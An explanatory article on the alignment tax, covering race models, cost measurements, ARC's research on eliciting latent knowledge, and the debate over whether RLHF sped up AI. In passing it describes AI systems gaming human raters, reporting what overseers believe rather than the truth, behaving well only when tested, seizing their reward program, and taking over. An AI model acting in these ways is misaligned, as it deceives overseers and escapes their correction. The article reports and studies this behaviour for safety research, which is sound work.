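An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, summarises two approaches that Christiano distinguished in his 2019 talk. One is to get developers to pay the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate to pay it as a group. The other is to reduce the tax through research.

Researchers can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. They can advance algorithms that are already easier to align, or they can find a way to align the algorithms that developers already use. For instance, if people can follow how one kind of AI reaches its decisions, researchers could improve it until developers have no reason to prefer a more opaque kind. Christiano took the second approach when he used a dangerous AI design as a benchmark and looked for a safer variant. The second approach requires fewer changes from developers, who can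 keep using whatever works best.

Besides helping with the alignment tax, work on coordination can help society handle the other effects of AI, according to a newsletter summary in the comments on Christiano's post *ai alignment landscape*. The summary's example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Concerns about publishing it led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model.

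An example shows how the two approaches interact. Suppose five developers would accept an alignment tax of up to 2, 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent respectively. All five would accept a tax of 1 percent, but two would refuse 8 percent. Research lowers the tax, and coordination raises the lowest of the five limits, for instance through a common standard that no developer would adopt alone. The table gives the number of developers who would refuse if an agreement raised every limit to at least a certain minimum.

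| Alignment tax | No agreement | Minimum of 5% | Minimum of 10% | Minimum of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the tax is 20 percent, an agreement to accept any tax up to 10 percent achieves nothing, because three developers still refuse. If research has cut the tax to 8 percent, the same agreement means every developer accepts it. With the research alone, only one of the three would have accepted the tax, and that might not help much if a few defectors can outgrow everyone else.

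Research that lowers the tax also leaves less for negotiators to do. For all five developers to accept a 20 percent tax, negotiators have to raise the highest tax that three of them will accept by 18, 15 and 10 points, or 43 in total. For an 8 percent tax, they have to raise it for only two developers, by 6 and 3 points, or 9 in total. Cutting the tax by 12 points therefore reduces the total increase needed by 34 points.

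The two approaches don't always reinforce each other. An agreement adds nothing if research reduces the tax to 1 percent, and a strong enough agreement can succeed even if the tax stays at 20 percent.

The five figures probably also depend on one another, since a developer may be less willing to accept the tax when its rivals refuse it. Suppose every refusal halves what each remaining developer will accept. With a tax of 4 percent, only the least willing developer refuses at first. But its refusal cuts the next figure from 5 to 2.5 percent, so a second developer refuses, and this continues until even the developer that would have accepted 50 percent refuses. With a tax of 1 percent, no developer refuses. The halving is arbitrary, but in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

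### The race model

Armstrong and colleagues didn't assume how much each developer would sacrifice. They worked it out from what each one stands to gain. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.
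- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

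In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

The teams are then alike, so they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it would have won anyway, it now has a slightly larger chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. This happens at

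*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* is 2, meaning the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by abandoning safety, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
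|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every column. Knowledge of capabilities also makes it more likely. A team that knows it is weak has reason to compensate by taking risks. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, whereas a leader that is one point ahead can be completely safe.

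Both results have exceptions. If capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, more teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

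The formula can also be used to compare reducing the tax with making teams more willing to accept it. In the original model, complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If a better method reduced this loss to *k* points, the teams would choose *s* = *µ*/(*ken*) when none of them knows its own capability or any other team's. With five teams, full enmity and *µ* at 2, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving either the loss from safety or the enmity lowers that chance to 20 percent, and halving both lowers it to zero.

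Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks, so people could do little to change it. But they suggested directing research towards approaches where this gain is small, which is close to Christiano's idea of advancing algorithms that are easier to align. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity between teams by building trust or merging projects. Friendlier teams could also agree to be safer than they would be in equilibrium.

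Their result about information adds to the worry that inspections could intensify a race, though they acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, so it leaves out developers who underestimate the danger.

### What a developer gives up

Both models represent the tax as a single number. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides it into lost performance, the cost of development and the delay before release. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, and his main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

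The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the new training. Leike preferred to express lost performance as the extra computing power that a model needs to get back to its old level. If an aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much computing power, so the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gave 40 percent, because he forgot to subtract the one answer that those tasks would have needed anyway.)

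Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20 percent as much as GPT-3, including collecting human feedback, paying researchers and writing the training software. He thought most of the effort would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, the share spent on alignment would shrink as models grow, as Christiano's standard of sublinear overhead requires. In practice, though, Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning their larger models because those models are worth more.

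The delay had also shrunk, from about nine months for GPT-3 to three months for a pretty good model in 2022, because OpenAI could reuse its data and software. But he did not expect this progress to continue by itself, because at some point people will struggle to judge a model's work and the existing methods will no longer be enough.

A delay puts a developer behind only if its rivals avoid the same delay. Companies that sell chatbots train them to follow instructions because customers find raw language models hard to use. This training takes time and money, but it is hardly a competitive disadvantage. For the argument from competition, the alignment tax that matters is the time and money a careful developer spends on work that a careless one can skip.

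### How the tax changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how the tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful, measuring it as spending on safety divided by spending on capability. Some safety problems can be solved once and the solution reused cheaply, as with fire-resistant building materials. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because every advance creates new ways to attack. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals but still make every transmission slightly less efficient.

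He expected most dangerous technologies to need little safety spending at first, when they are too weak to do much harm. The tax would typically peak later, when developers have to pay for safety research as well as the running cost of keeping the technology safe. Once nothing important is left to discover about the technology, only the running cost would remain.

An average can hide that peak. The following figures are invented.

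| Stage | Spending on capability | Tax needed for safety | Safety spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | 60% | $60 billion |
| 4 | $1 trillion | 5% | $50 billion |

The tax averages 10 percent over the four stages, but a developer that paid 10 percent in every stage would be $50 billion short in the third. The small amount it overspent in the first stage would make no difference. None of the five developers in the earlier example would pay what the third stage requires, not even the one that accepts a tax of 50 percent.

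Cotton-Barratt guessed that the height of the tax's peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. He put the tax's long-run level last. Christiano's standard of sublinear overhead concerns only the long-run level, so a method could meet it and still have far too much overhead at the peak.

For AI, Cotton-Barratt expected the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, AI might be doing much of the capability research but less of the safety research, because capability is easier to measure than safety. If he is right, a low tax on today's models is weak evidence of a low tax at the peak.

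He also pointed out that a higher tax makes a technology safer by degrees, rather than turning it from unsafe to safe. For AI, nobody knows how much a given amount of spending on safety would lower the risk, so developers who agreed to pay 20 percent might be paying several times too much or far too little.

### What recent experiments measured

Many recent experiments on the tax use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in two stages. The first stage improved its reasoning but made it less safe. The second restored its safety and undid some of the improvement in reasoning. They used two sets of safety examples, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the set that improved safety more also reduced the model's general ability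 more.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax in such experiments as the drop in a model's reasoning score between the start and end of safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax. This definition makes experiments easy to compare, but equal drops can reduce a model's usefulness to users by very different amounts.

Suppose that a model can retry whenever it fails, that a reliable checker recognises correct answers, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. The proportional increase in computing power needed to make up for a drop in the success rate is then the points lost divided by the new rate. A model that falls from 90 to 80 percent needs 12.5 percent more attempts to get back to its old score, while one that falls from 20 to 10 percent needs twice as many. If safety training has left a model unable to solve certain problems, more attempts will not help.

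Researchers have found several ways to reduce the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes better training data and reviews other remedies. During safety training, one group froze the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning, and another got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. The 2025 survey found that a slight loss remained even after such remedies, and it defines the tax as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must come at the expense of the other. That seems wiser than treating the loss as inevitable, since a new remedy may still eliminate it.

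The measured tax also depends on the baseline. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful safety training makes a model's answers to harmless questions, and compares the loss across languages. A safety-trained model might answer badly in some language because of its training, or because it never knew the language well. Comparing it with a version that had no safety training separates the two causes. If safety training lowered a model's score from 85 to 80 in one language and from 62 to 60 in another, the tax would be larger in the first, even though the model is worse in the second.

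These experiments measure a different tax from the one Christiano was worried about. Safety training of this kind mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas Christiano calls a model aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. A model can refuse every request for a weapon without being aligned in this sense, and an aligned model can help an operator who wants something terrible. The experiments also cover only models whose answers researchers can still check, and they measure lost performance but not development costs or delays.

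*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to the original question, because it concerns a model's general tendency to behave in an aligned way. The method adds synthetic text to the pretraining data, so developers don't need a new algorithm or network design. It had a marginal effect on general capabilities, which the researchers hoped to remove with small changes. They also expected developers to adopt a safety technique more readily if it is simple to add and barely reduces performance. The results are encouraging for today's models, but they don't show whether such tendencies would persist in a system far more capable than its overseers.

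### Who bears the tax

A developer that pays the tax alone bears most of it. Suppose a service sells for $100 and costs $70 to provide, and alignment adds 10 percent to the cost. If rivals don't pay, the careful developer has to keep its price at $100, and its profit falls from $30 to $23, almost a quarter. If every developer has to pay, they can all charge $107, and their customers bear the cost. An agreement therefore makes the tax easier for developers to accept, even if the tax stays the same size.

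Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. Christiano thought society could probably handle a gap of that size. Both can be right, because a loss that would ruin one company can be manageable when a government spreads it across the whole industry.

Some of the tax falls directly on users. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike treated this as a possible example of customers avoiding the tax, but noted that the products differed in other ways.

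Customers reward alignment when they notice the benefit themselves. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, people on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was given a few examples to guide it. By this measure the tax was strongly negative, although the comparison didn't include any loss from content restrictions.

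Competition will supply helpfulness, which is one part of alignment, without any agreement, because its alignment tax is negative. But this doesn't show that competition will also prevent failures customers can't foresee when they choose a product, such as a system that serves its users well for years and then turns against people.

An AI system that does alignment research can bear a much higher performance tax because it doesn't have to win customers. Leike imagined that the alignment research for each new generation of AI would cost 1 percent as much as developing that generation. With a tax of 1,000 percent, the research would cost 11 times as much, but still only 11 percent of the cost of development. This works only if the tax doesn't build up from one generation to the next. A second 1,000 percent tax on top of the first would raise the cost of the research to 121 percent of the cost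 of development. Delay would still be a problem, because developers have to slow down or pause if alignment research falls behind, and Leike expected that to be very difficult to coordinate.

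## Whether a cheap general method of alignment can exist

Every alignment tax measured so far is for a particular method applied to a particular kind of model. When developers switch to a new kind of AI, the old method may stop working or impose a much higher tax. Christiano wanted a general method that would keep the tax low for whatever kind of AI developers build.

### A recipe for any research programme

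In the comments on Taylor's account of Christiano's disagreement with MIRI, Christiano first described a general method of alignment as a way to turn any AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work, however large the AI. Dai thought it was obvious that no such method exists.

Christiano then settled for an alignment method for one research programme at a time, such as the search for better network designs to run on ever larger computers. The method would use the programme's own hardware, designs and algorithms, and its overhead would be sublinear, so it would shrink as a share of the total.

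Taylor explained that the recipe should start from other people's work because alignment researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, and so are unlikely to find a better way to build AI than everyone else. If an unaligned system is capable for some reason, alignment researchers should try to build an aligned system that is capable for the same reason, or show why this is impossible. For instance, if a system is capable because training selected the network that scored best on a measure of competence, the same training with a measure of both competence and alignment might produce an aligned system.

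### A solution or an obstruction

Christiano suspected that a recipe exists for some research programmes and not for others, and he expected to find out which. According to Taylor, Christiano's experience of technical research had taught him that almost every problem is either solvable with reasonable effort or impossible for a good reason.

Taylor's example was a model that learns from one kind of data and then has to make predictions about clearly different data. Nobody can guarantee that it will do well, because two models can make the same predictions on all the training data and completely different ones on the new data. A researcher who knows this can stop looking for a guarantee and ask what further information would help. Taylor also gave an exception, a large family of problems called NP-complete, for which nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists.

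In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said that many algorithm problems made up at random will be impossible, many of the others will take a year to solve, and many of the rest will take ten or a hundred years. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would completely solve alignment on paper in advance, and believed MIRI would put the chance far lower.

These expectations come from precisely stated problems, and alignment isn't one, because nobody has defined what it means for a neural network to "try" to do something. Christiano accepted that messier problems are more likely to just need a lot of work, so his bet is least secure where alignment is hardest to define.

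Christiano thought a clear obstruction would persuade people better than a vague warning. Developers who work by trial and error can always hope that the next fix will succeed, unless they see a good argument that no fix can work. Researchers could also use an obstruction to decide which of their requirements to relax. If they learned that no recipe works perfectly at every scale, for example, they might still find one that works nearly all the time, and Christiano would then want to know how large the remaining gap was.

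Another participant in the 2017 discussion expected something less definite than a proof. Researchers might make aligned versions of many algorithms and find that each is weaker because it lacks some source of the original's power. They would then add an aligned version of that source and find that something else was missing. The participant thought that if researchers also had good reasons to expect this to continue forever, the result would be about as useful as a fundamental obstruction.

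### Objections to the recipe

Dai doubted that a cheap general method of alignment could be found. Human values are complicated, so a system that serves them will be more complicated than one with a simple goal, and will take more resources to design, maintain and protect. An enemy can try to manipulate the person who controls an aligned system, but a system that only makes paperclips has no such person. Each time developers improve an aligned system, they risk losing values that nobody can fully write down.

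Dai thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build one. In his view, aligned systems would require more resources for many messy, practical reasons. If he was right, Christiano might find neither an efficient general method nor a clear obstacle to one.

Christiano replied that he had never expected alignment to take no extra work. It might take 0.1 percent more work, 10 percent or 1,000 percent, and he had seen no strong argument for any of these. He was just as uncertain about the extra cost of running an aligned system. He guessed that both would be sublinear.

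Dai's reasons make it very likely that alignment takes some extra resources, but they don't show how the amount grows. Protecting the person in control might take about the same resources for a small system as for a large one, while preserving the system's values through every improvement might take more as improvements come faster. Christiano's guess has no more evidence behind it than Dai's pessimism does.

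Dai worried that recipes for two programmes might not cover a combination of them. This problem becomes more serious as techniques multiply, since ten techniques can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations of any size. Christiano planned to handle each technique first and then the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use. He expected many of these to cause no new difficulty, but admitted that the plan was unlikely to succeed without new abstractions.

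Taylor, who did research for MIRI, thought Christiano's approach was most likely to fail for another reason. Somebody designing their own AI needs only one design that works, which might be far easier to find than a recipe that works for every kind of AI. She was still somewhat optimistic about the recipe and pessimistic about the alternatives, because a design from a small group of safety researchers would also have to compete with the best AI that everyone else could build. If no recipe existed, she expected people looking for one to find a clear obstruction.

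Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about whether an alignment method has to keep working through radical changes in a system's intelligence. Christiano told AI Impacts that it didn't sound especially hard to breed an animal slightly smarter than humans that was also docile and friendly. MIRI's researchers objected that the animal wouldn't stay friendly if its intelligence changed radically. Christiano didn't see why it had to, since it could help him breed a slightly smarter one. If this works, researchers only need a method for the next step, unless small errors build up from one generation to the next, in which case the method has to hold over many steps.

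### The translation example

Christiano thought one example might defeat his most ambitious goal. Suppose a system learns to predict how people would rate a translation, then searches through possible translations and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. The system is useful because its search can find better translations than the raters it learned from would have written.

But the highest-rated translation isn't necessarily the most accurate. People make mistakes when they rate translations, and a powerful search will find wording that exploits their mistakes, such as a fluent sentence that misleads the reader about the original. In principle, it could even find text that manipulates the reader. Weakening the search would make this less likely, but would also make the system much less useful.

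Careful checking could make the overhead grow linearly with the size of the search. If a person checks only the winning translation, it may be the one that is best at fooling them. If a more reliable judge has to assess every candidate, a search through ten times as many candidates needs ten times as much judging. Christiano thought examples of this kind might lead to a proof that the overhead must be linear for some kinds of AI. Earlier obstacles had come to seem surmountable, but he considered it entirely possible that he would eventually find one that did not.

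A later version of the problem is about Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. A model has read a lot of Klingon and English, but its users know only English. They can ask it to explain a Klingon expression but can't tell which of two plausible explanations is right. Training the model on their ratings would reward explanations that sound convincing.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), it had a reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. In a 2021 report, ARC posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to train an AI system to report what it believes instead of what it predicts a person would think.

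Suppose an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have detected the theft, but the people still believe the diamond is there. If they trained the system by rewarding answers that seemed right to them, it may have learned to report what they already believe. An honest system would give the same answers in every case that people can check correctly, so those cases can't show which kind of system the training produced.

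A solution would help with translation too, because people could ask whether the highest-rated translation was accurate and get an answer based on all the information the system had learned. They could also compare a system's internal assessment of a plan with its stated assessment.

ARC came to look for an answer in explanations of how networks produce their outputs. It described this work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, with formal verification, which proves that a program has a certain property. ARC didn't expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, but an algorithm could use them to predict what a network would do.

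### Predicting behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its work in 2025, starts from a simple plan. Developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to produce fewer such outputs.

A clever enough model might fool the detector, a problem that ARC is addressing separately. Even with a perfect detector, developers need to know how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and they can't practically measure very small probabilities by testing random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Developers would need about 10^18 tests to see it once. If they understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent, they could estimate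 the three probabilities separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply them.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, compares such understanding with ordinary testing. Running a network on *N* random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an estimate of its average output, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately in about the same time. The algorithm has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions, because an explanation could simply contain the answer to any one of them.

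The algorithm also can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose it starts with no reason to expect any output but zero, then tries 100 of a billion inputs and gets an output of one each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average output as one. ARC's algorithm has to estimate it as one ten-millionth unless it finds a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. This restriction is useful because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

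The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to build its explanation of a network while the network is learning. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an ARC researcher gave his own view in 2026, explains why. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from running it. Analysing a finished network scrambled like this would be hopeless. This argument supports Christiano's choice of a recipe that starts from a research programme's products instead of a finished AI. It also suggests that the method may not help someone who downloads a model without a record of its training.

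ARC calculated that if finding the explanation took as long as training the network, the alignment tax would be 100 percent, which it called "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe." That is plainly true for humanity as a whole, but an individual developer would have to spend twice as much on training while its rivals did not. If training makes up a third of the developer's total costs, those costs rise by a third, and its system is 75 percent efficient by Christiano's early measure, compared with the 90 percent he thought society could probably manage.

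A constant tax of 100 percent also falls short of the sublinear cost he asked for in 2017. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 post about taking over as the centre's executive director, he wrote that ARC was prepared to give up on a method that didn't scale as well as training itself. This newer standard allows the method's cost to grow as fast as the cost of training, but no faster.

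### What ARC had achieved by 2026

ARC has made the most progress with untrained networks with random weights. It has an algorithm that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on its methods. For trained networks, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on a very simple kind with one wide hidden layer, where training changes only the connections to the output. In an earlier experiment on estimating the probability of rare outputs, a different method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

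Several other parts of the plan are at an even earlier stage. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's learned structure into a useful explanation, and that continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent little time on real-world data or on how to specify what a system should be aligned to, which the article described as the most neglected part.

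One commenter on Christiano's post thought this neglected part was the whole problem. The same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what people meant and what happens afterwards, so a complete explanation of a network wouldn't show whether it was aligned. Christiano answered similar questions by suggesting a more limited use, in which an algorithm could estimate the chance that people investigating an incident would find something that looked horribly wrong. This estimate should jump when a system starts trying to take over. He thought answering this kind of question would require solving the core difficulties of alignment, but acknowledged that a system might still take over in a way no investigation would reveal.

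In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said the plan depends mainly on two bets. He thought it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gave less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* suggests that because training already finds general theories that let a network predict far more facts than it could memorise, a similar search might find compact explanations.

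Christiano put the chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. His earlier estimate, from 2019, was one in three, but it covered any solution on paper, not just one organisation's plan with a deadline.

He also thought a new method might not be necessary. He gave a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. In the remaining cases, a competitive method already exists in principle, though he warned that developers might still fail to apply it well enough. If ARC's bet was going to fail, he saw a significant chance that this would become clear within 6 to 12 months. Such a failure could leave other routes to a general method open, so it would not by itself be the obstruction he had hoped to find in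 2017.

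## How research on competitive alignment speeds up AI in general

A method that makes the most capable AI systems do what their users want also makes them more useful and profitable. When safety research advances AI in general as a side effect, researchers call this a capability externality. Research that aims to meet Christiano's standard of competitiveness is prone to this effect. If developers who care mainly about profit adopt a method because it is profitable, they will spend some of the earnings on building stronger systems.

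Research on competitive alignment does more harm than good if it speeds up dangerous AI more than it helps people prepare. For example, research that brings dangerous AI a month closer and a working alignment method a year closer is still worth doing. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) weighed the two effects for his own best-known work, and other forum users disputed his conclusion at length.

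### Routes of acceleration

Research on competitive alignment speeds up AI most directly through training methods. A reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes two imaginary researchers who study how an AI might tamper with the program that rewards it. They punish the AI whenever it comes close to tampering and, to make the test more realistic, reward it for exploring. The AI leaves the reward program alone for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, then takes control of it in a single episode. The experiment gives the researchers a useful warning, but it also shows that rewarding exploration makes a system more capable. The commenter admitted that the second result would surprise nobody, because others had already tried such rewards.

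Alignment research can also turn a capable model into a usable product. A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, even if it could have answered. Training it to answer adds little knowledge but makes it a product customers will pay for.

Sales and publicity then attract investment, which pays for chips, researchers and larger training runs. A visible success may also persuade other companies to enter the field. This can happen even if the method stays secret, because investors only need to see the product.

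Finally, safety researchers bring talent and prestige to the laboratories they join. Christiano thought the best argument that people like him had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all, with or without human feedback. A laboratory with well-known safety researchers may also find it easier to hire others who want to work somewhere responsible.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

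Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a hand-written reward with people's judgements. People choose the better of two outputs, many times over. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. People only have to recognise good behaviour, which is often much easier than describing or demonstrating it.

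Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that AI systems can learn from human feedback with little human work. They tested this on simulated robots and Atari video games by having people compare short clips of the system's behaviour. The feedback covered less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to define in a hand-written reward, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

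Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next. An early prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started the larger team that Christiano later ran. The team finished its first language-model project in 2019.

By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to make InstructGPT. People preferred it to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time when the two models were the same size, and still preferred it when it was far smaller. For a company that sells access to models, this looks much like a large gain in capability, because the smaller model is also far cheaper to run.

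OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a simple chat page that anyone could use for free. One of Christiano's critics cited a Reuters report on an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January, faster than any earlier consumer application.

### Christiano's accounting

In a footnote that he added long after publication, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He also offered what he called wild guesses about the size of his effect: he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

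His estimate is low partly because he expected others to develop the method anyway. If a technique makes AI progress 1 percent faster, and safety researchers find it two years before anyone else would have, the field gains about a week over those two years. The early discovery adds nothing after that, because the field would have had the technique by then anyway.

Christiano also argued that RLHF had little effect on AI companies' profits at the time. Imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written or chosen by people, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but by then companies would have had strong reasons to develop it themselves. More generally, he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of AI progress, because they are few and are not trying to speed it up.

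On the other side, he claimed several benefits:

- Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. A working version let people study those problems.
- More ambitious methods use the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict becomes the training signal.
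- Safety researchers learned how to turn an idea into a working system. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated without this kind of experience.

Christiano doubted that people should want to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what they ask. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. If developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate their systems for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once people noticed what the systems could do. Slower investment now could also mean that investment starts from a lower base and grows faster later. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he especially wanted to avoid a sudden jump at that stage. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

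A commenter replied that people could notice what AI can do and decide together not to rush. The commenter also pointed out that reckless developers would benefit from more advanced AI too. Christiano's argument is therefore weaker for anyone who thinks developers can agree to slow down, since developers could then use the extra time without having to make it up later.

### What the critics disputed

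The most persistent critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so found it strange to call RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. The critic also thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it as a conversational assistant and making it easy to use, and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

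Two OpenAI models offered a rough test of how much RLHF helps. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples and highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have trained text-davinci-003 on different data. Another commenter tried conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better, but that difference could also reflect any other changes OpenAI had made.

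Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer stronger evidence. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that well-made models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, where users had planted pages for it to find. The case shows that an average score can hide failures that would embarrass a company, but we can't tell from it how much RLHF would have helped.

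They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have developed the method. According to the critic, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT. The critic excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had probably built ChatGPT and would have found this method or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

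#### The size of the effect

The critic defended the $10 billion figure by estimating that total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion. That total might vary by about half from year to year, and successful products might cause half of the variation. Successful products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to be responsible for only 8 to 20 percent of that to reach $10 billion. Another commenter thought the totals were too high, since $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment.

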